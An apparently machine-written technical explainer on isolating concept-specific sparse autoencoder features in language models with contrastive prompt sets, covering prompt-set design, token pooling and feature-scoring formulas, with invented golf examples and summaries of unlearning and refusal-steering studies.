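# Isolating concept-specific sparse features in language models with contrastive prompt sets

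## Sparse features and what makes one specific to a concept

Contrastive feature selection finds the parts of a language model's internal state that belong to one concept, such as golf or virology. It starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary of thousands. To find the few features that belong to golf, a researcher runs the model on prompts about golf and on prompts that match them in everything but the topic, then looks for features that activate differently on the two sets. Researchers often want to remove those features so that the model loses the concept but otherwise works as before.

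The method grew out of dictionary learning, an older technique for describing data as sums of a few learned elements. In autumn 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied SAEs to language models and obtained features that were much easier to interpret than single neurons. Studies that removed features followed in 2024. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) removed a profession classifier's reliance on gender by deleting features that a human judge had marked as irrelevant to the task, and *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tried to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology.

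### The residual stream and why neurons mix concepts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Partway through the model, the vector at the word "putt" carries information about the word and the sentence so far, all added together.

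There is little reason to expect each number in the vector to stand for one concept, with the 300th, say, measuring golf. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain that layers read from and write to the stream through matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same function in completely different coordinates. In practice the symmetry is imperfect. In a 200-million-parameter model, they found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which they provisionally attribute to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the model's weights during training. So training does favour some coordinates, but it falls far short of giving each concept its own.

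Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are more likely to be meaningful, but they mix concepts too. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Switching it off to remove the citations would also damage the model's handling of the other three.

The leading explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, and a model has far more than 512 things to represent. According to the hypothesis, the model represents each one as a direction spread over many neurons, and these directions overlap. This works only because most concepts are absent from most text. Golf and Korean rarely appear at the same token, so an overlap between their directions causes little interference.

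### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to recover those overlapping directions. It has two halves. The encoder takes the model's vector x and computes an activation for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector of weights, aᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The activation is therefore zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present, and its size gives the strength. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's decoder direction dᵢ, a vector of length one in the same space as x, and adds everything up. The result only approximates x, so the full equation, as Marks and colleagues write it, has a term for what is missing:

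x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b + ε(x)

The sum is the part of x that the features account for. The vector b is an offset that is the same at every token. The last term, ε(x), is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. If a golf feature has an activation of 6 at the word "putt", it contributes 6 times its decoder direction to the model's state there. Setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) subtracts that vector from the state.

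Training adjusts the encoder and decoder while the language model itself stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues minimise this loss, where x̂ is the reconstruction, that is, x without the error term:

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first part penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity, with α setting the balance between them. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k largest activations. Either way, few features are active at once. Several removal studies use the same SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. It has about 16,000 features, and about 59 of them are active on an average token.

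The training loss doesn't refer to golf or any other concept. Training produces features identified only by number, and people work out afterwards what they stand for, which is why a selection procedure is necessary.

The reconstruction error is too large to ignore. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, it accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in x, and removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Bricken and colleagues replaced the output of the 512 neurons in a one-layer model with the SAE's reconstruction. With 4,096 features, the reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that those neurons provide, and with 131,072 features, 94.5 percent. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, also note that wider SAEs leave less error.

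A researcher who edits some features should add the error term ε(x) back afterwards, since otherwise the damage from omitting it will look like damage from the edit. Some of what the model represents about golf may also be in ε(x), and editing features cannot remove that part.

### Feature splitting and absorption

A dictionary may well contain several golf features, and how many depends on its size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on the same model and counted the features for base64, an encoding that turns binary data into strings of letters and digits. The dictionary of 512 features had one. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They call this feature splitting. In the same way, a small dictionary might have a single golf feature where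 a larger one has separate features for golf equipment, tournaments and courses.

Splitting is mostly an inconvenience, because the pieces remain recognisable and a researcher can select them together. Absorption is a more serious problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that begin with S but, for no visible reason, not on "short". A different feature, one for the word "short" in its various forms, was active there instead.

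The narrow "short" feature represented the word's first letter in place of the general feature. Chanin and colleagues compared both features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a first letter S. The "short" feature's decoder direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as the general feature's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's state. Ablating the "short" feature affected the model's spelling of the word far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

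The sparsity penalty causes this. Every "short" starts with S, so representing both facts about that token separately takes two active features. An SAE that folds the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature needs only one, and reconstructs x just as well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy setting with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE learned a general feature that did not activate when the narrower one was active.

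They found absorption in every SAE they tested, at higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their experiments on real models all concern first letters, where the right answer is easy to check, so the rate for topics like golf is unknown. But absorption needs only a hierarchy of concepts, and topics also form hierarchies, as putting is part of golf and golf is a sport. A golf feature could therefore fail to activate on sentences about putting because a putting feature has absorbed it.

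### Three claims about a specific feature

Someone who calls a feature "specific to golf" may be making any of three claims. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Bricken and colleagues call a feature sensitive to a concept if it is active whenever the concept is present. They tested this on a feature for Arabic script, because the characters themselves show which text counts. The feature did well but missed, for example, several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. In a contrastive study, a researcher tests sensitivity by checking how many prompts in the target set, the prompts that contain the concept, activate the feature.

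A feature can also be active *only* when the concept is present, which Bricken and colleagues call activation specificity. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data but 81 percent of the tokens on which their Arabic script feature was active. That share rose from 25 percent where the feature was barely active to 98 percent at activations above 5, so a list of a feature's strongest examples will make it look more specific than it is. A feature can be specific without being sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that is active almost exclusively on apostrophes but misses many of them. Testing specificity requires text without the concept, which comes from the matched set (prompts of the same form and general subject) and the unrelated set (ordinary text about other things).

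The remaining claim is that removing the feature changes outputs about the concept and no others. Activations cannot establish this, because an SAE learns only from the model's internal vectors, so a feature might reflect a pattern in the text that the rest of the model does not use. Farrell and colleagues found a case like this, a biology feature that was active on a biology question but did not change the answer when set to zero. By contrast, setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

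Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the causal claim measurable in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They train a classifier for each of several related concepts, ablate the features that belong to one concept, and check that its classifier gets worse while the others do not. In a contrastive study, scoring features by their effect on the output gives a first estimate. The proper test is to remove the selected features at the end and measure side effects, meaning changes in outputs that do not involve the concept. "Specificity" alone, as opposed to "activation specificity", means the size of the effect on the concept compared with those side effects.

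Definitions in the literature do not always cover all three. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A feature could fully meet this definition and still have no effect on the model's output.

### The golf example

Suppose a researcher wants to isolate golf from sports writing in general. The model should lose its knowledge of golf but keep its knowledge of tennis, football and what sports reports have in common, such as scores, injuries and close finishes. The target set holds prompts like "She lined up her putt on the final green", and the matched set holds prompts like "She steadied her serve on the final point". The unrelated set contains recipes, contracts and weather reports. The SAE has 16,000 features, and four of them show the kinds of behaviour the procedure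 must distinguish. The figures, which are invented, give the share of prompts in which each feature is active on at least one token.

| Feature | Target set (golf) | Matched set (other sports) | Unrelated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | 80% | 2% | 0% |
| Putting | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Sport | 95% | 96% | 3% |
| The word "green" | 45% | 3% | 9% |

The sport feature is the most sensitive to golf of the four, but removing it would badly damage the tennis reports. It is a shared feature, about as active on the matched set as on the target set, and comparing the two sets is meant to screen out such features. The "green" feature passes that comparison because greens are rare in tennis and football. Only the unrelated set reveals that it isn't specific to golf, since it is also active on text about salads and traffic lights.

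The golf feature looks excellent, but it is inactive on 20 percent of the golf prompts. Suppose most of those prompts are about putting, and the putting feature is active on enough of them to make up 17 percent of the target set. The two features together then cover 97 percent of the set. A researcher who removed only the golf feature would leave the model's ability to write about putting largely intact, and might wrongly conclude that removing features does not work. The table does not show whether removing both features would stop the model from writing about golf.

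In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared abstracts on expert-level virology with abstracts on general biology and selected features that were active more often and more strongly on the virology abstracts.

The researcher first writes the prompt sets, runs the model on them and records every feature's activations. The researcher then scores each feature by how strongly it is associated with golf, based on its activations, its effect on the output, or both. These scores are turned into a mask, a set of weights that sets how much of each feature to remove. Before removing anything, the researcher tests whether the selected features respond to golf itself or only to words common in golf prompts. The researcher then removes the features and measures what else has changed.

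## Writing the prompt sets

Whether a feature counts as specific to golf depends on what the researcher compares golf with. The table below shows how much this choice matters, using invented figures for the four golf features. Each value is the share of golf prompts on which a feature is active minus the share in one of the other two sets.

| Feature | Golf minus other sports | Golf minus unrelated text |
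|---|---|---|
| Golf | 78 points | 80 points |
| The word "green" | 42 points | 36 points |
| Putting | 30 points | 30 points |
| Sport | −1 point | 92 points |

When golf prompts are compared with unrelated text, such as recipes and contracts, the sport feature ranks first, ahead of the golf feature. A better scoring formula wouldn't help, because only prompts about other sports contain information about what golf shares with a sport like tennis.

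### Near and far contrasts

Two removal studies chose opposite kinds of contrast for almost the same subject. Farrell and colleagues used a far contrast, comparing bioweapons-related text from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active too often on WikiText (on more than 1 percent of tokens, for example) and, of the rest, kept those most often active on the WMDP text. A feature for ordinary cell biology could pass both steps, since most Wikipedia articles are about other subjects.

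The feature chosen for a case study shows how broad "biology-related" can be. It is active on text about evolution, natural selection, mutations and adaptation, all of which are in school textbooks. Its activation reached 10.88 on the WMDP data and only 2.6 on ordinary web text, but it probably would not look so specific if the comparison text were a biology textbook.

Ashuach and colleagues compared two similar sets of text, 5,000 virology abstracts and 5,000 general biology abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Both sets share the abstract format and laboratory vocabulary, so features for these tend to drop out of the comparison. In one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the features most associated with the virology abstracts concerned yellow fever, viral infections in mammals and the spread of disease. Features for clinical research and the brain were associated with the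 general biology abstracts. If the comparison set had been WikiText, the clinical research feature might well have counted as hazardous.

Even this contrast isolates virology in general, not just its dangerous parts. One of the top ten virology features in Gemma 2 2B was for vaccines and immunization, which most people would want the model to keep knowing about. General biology abstracts do little to keep this feature from being selected, and harmless text about viruses, such as vaccination advice, would do more. Two other features in the top ten had odd labels, one about flowers and one about financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues found that the flower feature was active on texts about viral replication and the crisis feature on texts about poisoning and terrorism. If a single SAE feature represents both flowers and viruses, no choice of prompts will separate them.

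The matched set should therefore contain the topics closest to the concept among those the model must keep. But if the set is too close to the concept, the comparison can miss features the researcher wants to remove. Comparing golf with minigolf, for example, would exclude the putting feature because it is active in both sets.

### Minimal pairs and topic-matched sets

The tightest form of matching is the minimal pair, two prompts that differ in a single word or phrase, such as "He spent Sunday watching the golf" and "He spent Sunday watching the tennis". Grammar, mood and the rest of the wording are the same, so they can't explain a difference in feature activations between the two. Linguists have large collections of such pairs. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses one called BLiMP, which covers 13 grammatical phenomena. In each BLiMP pair,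 one sentence obeys a rule that the other breaks. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design on an image model, with matched prompts that omit the concept and keep the rest of the description.

Minimal pairs work better for grammatical concepts than for a topic like golf. Much of a model's information about golf concerns bunkers, handicaps and particular courses, and changing one word can't turn "She took two putts from the fringe" into a sentence about tennis. When the changed word is "golf" itself, a feature for that string would score as well as a feature for the sport.

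Topic-matched sets, such as the PubMed abstracts, use the same kind of text on the same general subject on both sides, but the sentences aren't paired. They cover far more of the concept, and a researcher can often collect thousands of examples, though many incidental differences remain. Paired texts can also be loosely matched. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses 5,000 pairs of stories that GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in a pair share a subject but differ in perspective, context or implication, any of which could explain why a feature differs between them.

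Adding prompts removes random differences between the sets, but not systematic ones. If all the golf reports come from a magazine and all the tennis reports from a news agency, a larger sample makes it more certain that a feature for magazine style gets selected. WMDP's cybersecurity texts, which Ashuach and colleagues also used, have the same problem. WMDP collected the hazardous passages by searching GitHub for phrases such as "network sniffing" and the harmless ones by searching for phrases such as "databases", so the search phrases themselves separate the sets.

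### Hard negatives

If the matched set covers only tennis, features for short grass or for balls dropping into holes would be mistaken for golf features, because they are rarely active on tennis reports. Hard negatives, prompts chosen because they are easy to confuse with the concept, help rule out such features. For golf, they could include prompts about snooker, croquet and lawn care, and sentences that use "drive", "iron" and "club" in their other senses.

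Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this kind of filter to search the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. The most active features on a single prompt often reflected its syntax, punctuation or particular words. They got better results by looking for features active on every prompt in a set and inactive on a set of negative prompts. Requiring activity on every prompt is too strict for a broad topic. The golf feature in the running example is active on 80 percent of the golf prompts, so the filter would reject it.

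Pooling the negatives can hide a feature's response to one near concept. Suppose the matched set has five near concepts with equal shares, and a feature for balls dropping into holes is active on 60 percent of the golf prompts, 60 percent of the snooker prompts and nothing else. It is active on only 12 percent of the whole matched set, so it looks like a good golf feature. The researcher should compare golf with each near concept separately and judge the feature by the worst result. This requires enough prompts for every near concept. Each added near concept also narrows what counts as golf. For example, including lawn care among the negatives rules out the feature for short grass.

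### Harmful requests that also differ in subject

Studies of how models refuse harmful requests often contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones. Bhargav and Zhu (2025) did this in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts* to make Llama 3 8B refuse more reliably. They scored 65,536 features on 100 pairs of prompts. The harmful prompts came from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on government and company policies, and the harmless ones came from a separate collection of machine-written everyday requests.

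The two prompts in such a pair have no particular connection, so they differ in subject and origin as well as harmfulness, and quite possibly in length and style. A feature that responds to any of these differences could score highly. Pairing the prompts this way does not help, because the average difference between the two sets is the same whichever harmless prompt goes with each harmful one.

Bhargav and Zhu then suppressed their top-scoring feature, which was more active on the harmful prompts. The model's safety score rose by 18.9 percent and its score for ordinary helpfulness by 11.1 percent, although these figures are for different steering strengths. Steering two other features raised safety by 8.8 and 10 percent at the highest strength, but helpfulness fell by 16 and 26 percent. The features therefore affect the model's answers, but the results don't establish what they represent.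 Bhargav and Zhu also chose a control feature that hardly differed between the sets, but they report no results for it, so we can't tell how much of the gain another edit of the same strength would have produced.

A closer pair would be "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" and "How do I replace my own lock?". Such pairs are not always available. *REINS* (2026), which includes a contrast-based method as a baseline, uses matched safe prompts as the harmless set on one benchmark. Other benchmarks in the study have no matched prompts, so it uses generic ones instead. The method's results could therefore differ between benchmarks because of the prompts alone. Covering many kinds of harm partly makes up for the lack of close pairs. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) draws its pairs from 11 categories of harm, from malware to fraud, each with five subcategories, so a feature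 tied to one subject is active on only a small part of the harmful set.

It may be impossible to separate harm from subject completely. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports that strengthening an "infectious disease" feature in Gemma 2 2B makes the model refuse a question about a laboratory experiment. If the harmful and harmless prompts had perfectly matched subjects, this feature would be active on both sides and drop out of the contrast, even though it contributes to refusal. Finding every cause of refusal therefore requires a wider contrast than finding only the features for harmfulness.

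### Prompts that share one template

People who write prompts by hand tend to reuse sentence structures. If every golf prompt begins "She lined up" and every tennis prompt begins "The match", features for those openings will look like features for the sports. Single words can cause the same confusion. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that a feature for "wait" can be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

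An independent researcher measured the effect of templates in Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, using an SAE with about 16,000 features. In an earlier experiment, the researcher had put abstract terms into sentences like "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" and concrete terms into sentences like "One of the components of limestone is". The two groups activated almost entirely separate features. But the groups differed in both terms and templates, so either could have caused the separation.

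In the new test, the researcher put ten abstract and ten concrete terms into the original templates and four generic ones, such as "Tell me about limestone", for a total of 100 prompts. Two further tests used the bare terms and about 280 Wikipedia sentences containing them. The researcher compared the groups using Jaccard similarity, the number of features active in both groups divided by the number active in at least one. It is 0 if the groups share no active features and 1 if they have exactly the same ones.

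| Prompts | Jaccard similarity of abstract and concrete |
|---|---|
| Original templates, different on each side | 0.059 |
| Generic templates, the same on both sides | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| The term alone | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

The separation is real, but the original templates exaggerated it. The overlap was three to four times as large when both sides used the same template. The Wikipedia figure is harder to interpret because the researcher changed both the text and the token position, reading activations at the term itself instead of at the last token.

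The researcher also counted the features that favoured the same side in at least four of the five templates. There were 57 on the concrete side and 18 on the abstract side, and only four of the abstract features favoured that side in all five. For an abstract concept, features selected with one template may therefore mostly reflect that template. All 75 features were also active somewhere in the Wikipedia sentences, though the researcher did not confirm that they still favoured the same side. About 30 percent seemed to be accidents of the word list, including a feature for the letter m, which several of the concrete words contain. Adding templates would not reveal these accidents, because the same twenty terms appear in every template. Twenty terms in one small model are too few to show how large such effects usually are, but a simple remedy is to use every template on both sides and vary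 the words as well.

Language models can write varied prompts if the researcher prevents repetition. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), which studies neurons rather than SAEs, requests one sentence at a time. Each request includes all the sentences so far and an instruction to write something different. The same model should write both sets, since otherwise the sets would also differ in style. Varied prompts add noise, so the researcher needs more of them.

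### Prompt length and which tokens to read

Prompt length matters most when the score is a count. Ashuach and colleagues cut every document to 1,000 characters, then counted the tokens on which each feature was active. Documents with the same number of characters can still have different numbers of tokens, because unusual words break into several tokens. In the template test, the tokenizer split "limestone" into "lim" and "estone". Suppose golf prompts average 24 tokens and tennis prompts 20. A feature active on every tenth token, whatever the topic, then has 2.4 active tokens per golf prompt and 2.0 per tennis prompt, a 20 percent difference due entirely to prompt length.

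Dividing by the number of tokens corrects this. A stricter design gives both prompts in a pair the same number of tokens and puts the changed word at the same position, so the researcher can compare them token by token. This makes the sentences stilted and limits the vocabulary, since the two words must split into the same number of tokens.

The choice of tokens to read activations from also affects which features the researcher finds. The model's state at each token reflects only the text so far, so its states at the first four words of "She lined up her putt on the final green" contain little information about golf. If the researcher averages over all nine words, a feature with an activation of 6 at "putt" and zero elsewhere has a mean of only 0.67. But averaging over every token doesn't require guessing where the concept appears, so it is a sensible default for long documents.

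Reading activations only at "putt" and "green" gives a stronger signal, but it favours features for individual words and misses golf passages that contain none of the listed words. Reading at the last token can capture features for the overall topic, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then. However, the last token must be the same in both prompt sets. In the running example, the last tokens are "green" and "point", so the researcher would partly be comparing those two words. Ending every prompt with a full stop solves this, but reading at the last token will still miss features that are active only at "putt". It is easiest to store the activations at every token and compare the features selected under each method.

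The first token needs separate treatment because some models have enormous activations there, which can dominate an average over tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 97 percent of the variance of Llama 3.1 8B's activations in a middle layer, but only 3 percent when the first position was left out. They also found 62 features that were active almost exclusively at the start of the text, and hardly any of these reappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different random starting point. Leaving out the first position is not always enough, since the dominant direction in Qwen 2.5 7B still accounted for 99.7 percent of the variance.

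### Separate prompts for selection and evaluation

With thousands of features to choose from, some will separate two small sets by chance. Suppose that 5,000 of the 16,000 features are each active on a random tenth of all prompts. With 20 prompts on each side, about seven of these features will be active on at least six golf prompts and no tennis prompts. They will separate the sets at least as well as the putting feature, which is active on 30 percent of the golf prompts and none of the others. With 100 prompts on each side, the expected number of features that match it by chance is practically zero.

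Testing on a new set of prompts can reveal features that only appeared to track the concept by chance, provided the new prompts are independent of the originals. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for SAE features using images, holds out 20 percent of a concept's images and keeps all the patches of one image on the same side of the split. The equivalent for text is to keep prompts together if they share a template or source document, or belong to the same minimal pair. Bhargav and Zhu evaluated their features on a different part of AIR-Bench, which avoids reusing prompts but does not remove any style common to the whole benchmark.

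Prompts held back for evaluation can't be used to select features. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split a fixed total of 15 variants in four different ways and measured how much the selected features agreed across splits and how reliable the resulting measurements were.

| Variants for selection | Variants for evaluation | Jaccard similarity of selected features | Split-half reliability |
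|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Selection was most consistent with ten variants, but that left only five for evaluation, and reliability was lowest. If prompts are scarce, the researcher has to decide whether consistency or reliability matters more. For a topic like golf, it is easier to write more prompts.

### Checking a prompt set

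Before removing anything, a researcher can test stability by splitting the target and matched sets in half, running the whole selection on each half, and comparing the two lists of features. If each list has 20 features and 12 appear in both, the lists contain 28 different features, so the Jaccard similarity is 12/28, or 0.43.

That similarity has to be judged against chance, so *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports such overlaps as a multiple of the chance level. If 400 features are ever active on the golf prompts, two random choices of 20 would share one feature on average, for a similarity of about 0.026, and 0.43 is roughly 17 times that. Counting all 16,000 features as candidates would lower the chance level so much that almost any overlap would look impressive.

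A single split can also show high agreement by chance, so it is better to average over several. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) divides tabular data into five parts and averages the agreement between every pair. Agreement was almost perfect on one dataset and lower on another, where more of the features were redundant. Feature splitting causes the same redundancy in SAEs, so low overlap is not a serious concern if one half of the prompts yields a feature for golf clubs and the other yields a feature for golf equipment.

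High overlap can also mislead. If all the golf prompts come from the same magazine, both halves will yield the same feature for magazine style. Using different templates and sources in each half exposes this kind of error.

For judging a prompt set, one's own or someone else's:

- Write down what the model must still know after the removal. The items closest to the concept should be in the matched set.
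- Delete the golf words from both sets and ask a person to tell them apart. If that is easy, the sets differ in something else.
- Look for templates, sources or authors that appear on one side only.
- Check that the target set covers the parts of the concept (putting, equipment, rules, famous players) and includes prompts without the word "golf".
- Count the prompts for each near concept. There should be enough to compare each one with the target set separately.
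- Compare the average number of tokens on the two sides, and check whether the score corrects for it.
- Find out which tokens the researcher read, whether they included the first one, and, if only the last, whether it was the same on both sides.
- Check that the evaluation prompts have new templates and new words, and come from different documents.
- Look for the split-half similarity along with its chance level and the number of features that counted as candidates.

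## Scoring features by how they activate

Running 100 golf prompts and 100 matched prompts of 20 tokens each through an SAE with 16,000 features produces 64 million activations, nearly all of them zero. The researcher has to reduce these to one score per feature, usually in two steps. Pooling first combines a feature's activations across the tokens of a prompt into one number for that prompt. A scoring formula then compares these numbers between the target and matched sets.

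### Pooling over tokens

The usual ways to pool activations are the maximum, the mean and the firing rate, which is the share of tokens where the activation is above zero. They can rank two features differently. If one feature has an activation of 6 at "putt" and zero elsewhere in a nine-word prompt, and another has an activation of 1 at every word, the first has the higher maximum but the second has the higher mean and firing rate.

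| Feature | Maximum | Mean | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active once, at 6 | 6 | 0.67 | 11% |
| Active everywhere, at 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The maximum suits a concept that a prompt may mention only once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses it to keep the strongest activation while reducing the influence of text length and repeated words. Length still matters somewhat, because a longer prompt gives a feature more chances to activate. A feature active on a random 1 percent of tokens will activate at least once in 18 percent of 20-token prompts and 33 percent of 40-token prompts.

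The mean suits longer passages that stay on one topic. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, compared safe and unsafe answers to the same questions and averaged each feature's activation over the answer's tokens. They left out the question's tokens, which come before the answer and so have the same activations whether the answer is safe or unsafe. Including them would only have diluted the difference.

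The firing rate ignores strength, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10. Weak activations are often less specific, as they were for the Arabic script feature. Counting only activations above some minimum reduces this problem.

"Firing rate" can also mean the share of *prompts* in which a feature is active at least once, as in the earlier golf tables. The two rates can differ greatly. A putting feature might be active in 30 percent of golf prompts but on only 2 percent of their tokens. Firing rates from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies define the rate the same way.

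### Differences and ratios of means

The simplest score is the difference of means, which is the feature's average on the target set minus its average on the matched set. The table below gives invented averages for six features in the golf example. Each value is the feature's maximum activation in a prompt, averaged over all prompts in a set.

| Feature | Target (golf) | Matched (other sports) | Unrelated |
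|---|---|---|---|
| A: golf terms | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B: sports contests | 9.0 | 8.0 | 0.1 |
| C: Scottish places | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| D: the word "course" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| E: punctuation | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| F: a rare feature | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If t is the target mean and m is the matched mean, the difference is t − m. The ratio is t / (m + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The normalised difference is (t − m) / (t + m), which lies between −1 and 1.

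| Feature | Difference | Ratio, ε = 0.001 | Ratio, ε = 0.01 | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: golf terms | 5.80 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 0.94 |
| B: sports contests | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| C: Scottish places | 1.40 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 0.88 |
| D: the word "course" | 2.50 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.71 |
| E: punctuation | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| F: a rare feature | 0.05 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

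The difference ranks the golf feature first and gives punctuation a score of zero. Because every decoder direction has length one, a difference of 5.8 means that the feature, at its strongest, adds 5.8 units more to the model's state on golf prompts than on the others.

The difference score is biased towards features with large activations. The sports feature B is almost as active on tennis and football as on golf, yet its difference is 1.0, not far below the Scottish feature's 1.4. Selecting every feature with a positive difference would therefore include B, even though it is a shared feature.

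The ratio corrects this, giving B a score barely above 1, but it is unstable for features that are almost never active. Feature F could get its mean of 0.05 from an activation of 5 on a single golf prompt out of 100. F has the highest ratio when ε is 0.001, but when ε is 0.01 it falls to fourth and the golf feature is first. The two change places at an ε of about 0.0017, so the top feature depends on a choice that few people would think to justify.

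The choice of ε effectively sets how active a feature must be for its ratio to be meaningful. Setting that minimum explicitly is clearer, for example by requiring activity on at least five target prompts before calculating a ratio. The normalised difference has the same problem because it ranks features exactly as the ratio would without ε, so it gives F a perfect score.

For video and image models, *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a feature's mean activation on the target by the logarithm of the ratio of that mean to its mean on the strongest rival, which can be the background or any other concept. It also discards features that are active in too few target samples. In the golf example, using the natural logarithm and taking the larger of the other two means as the rival, the scores are 20.4 for A, 4.8 for D, 4.1 for C, 1.1 for B, and only about 0.2 for F with an ε of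 0.001. Weighting by the target mean therefore prevents a rare feature from scoring highest on its ratio alone.

None of these formulas filters out the Scottish feature, because it is more active on the golf prompts. Perhaps this is because several of them mention St Andrews, and the matched set contains few Scottish places. Adding prompts about Scotland that don't mention golf would fix this.

### Scores based on how often features activate

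The firing-rate difference is the share of target prompts in which a feature is active minus the share of matched prompts in which it is active. Feature B would score near zero because it is active in almost every sports report.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, use a close relative of this score to find features for instructions. They made 800 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a text with an instruction, such as "Translate the sentence to French", and the same text without it. A feature's score is the share of pairs in which it is active with the instruction and inactive without it:

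Cᵢ = (number of pairs in which feature i switches on) / N

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes this as choosing the features that differ most in activation frequency. That is nearly right, but the score counts the pairs in which a feature switches on without subtracting those in which it switches off. Suppose a feature is active on a random half of all prompts, whatever the topic. It switches on in a quarter of the pairs and off in another quarter. Its firing-rate difference is zero, but its SAIF score is 0.25, almost as high as the 0.30 of a golf-putting feature that is active in 30 percent of golf prompts and no others.

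This matters most when the two prompts in a pair have little in common. He and colleagues used the same text in both prompts, so a feature for something in that text should often be active in both or in neither. Their score works best with such pairs. For golf and tennis reports collected separately, the ordinary difference in firing rates is safer.

He et al. kept the 15 highest-scoring features. In one layer, the tokens most associated with the 13th feature for translation into French were French words, while those for the 14th and 15th had no obvious connection to the instruction. So even among the top 15, a high consistency score doesn't guarantee that a feature has much to do with the concept.

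Wang and colleagues require a feature to pass two tests. Its difference of means must be at least α, and its firing-rate difference must be at least β:

select feature i if Δaᵢ ≥ α and Δfᵢ ≥ β

Δa is the difference in means, and Δf is the difference in the share of answers that activate the feature. The first test rejects features that are often active but too weak to matter. The second should reject B, which differs in strength but hardly in frequency. The combined rule can still miss narrow features. If β were 0.4, the putting feature would fail because it is active in only 30 percent of the golf prompts, no matter how strongly it activates.

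Wang and colleagues set both thresholds at the top 35 percent of features in their main experiment and at the top 4 percent in another. In an SAE with 16,000 features, 5,600 would pass each test alone at the first setting and 640 at the second.

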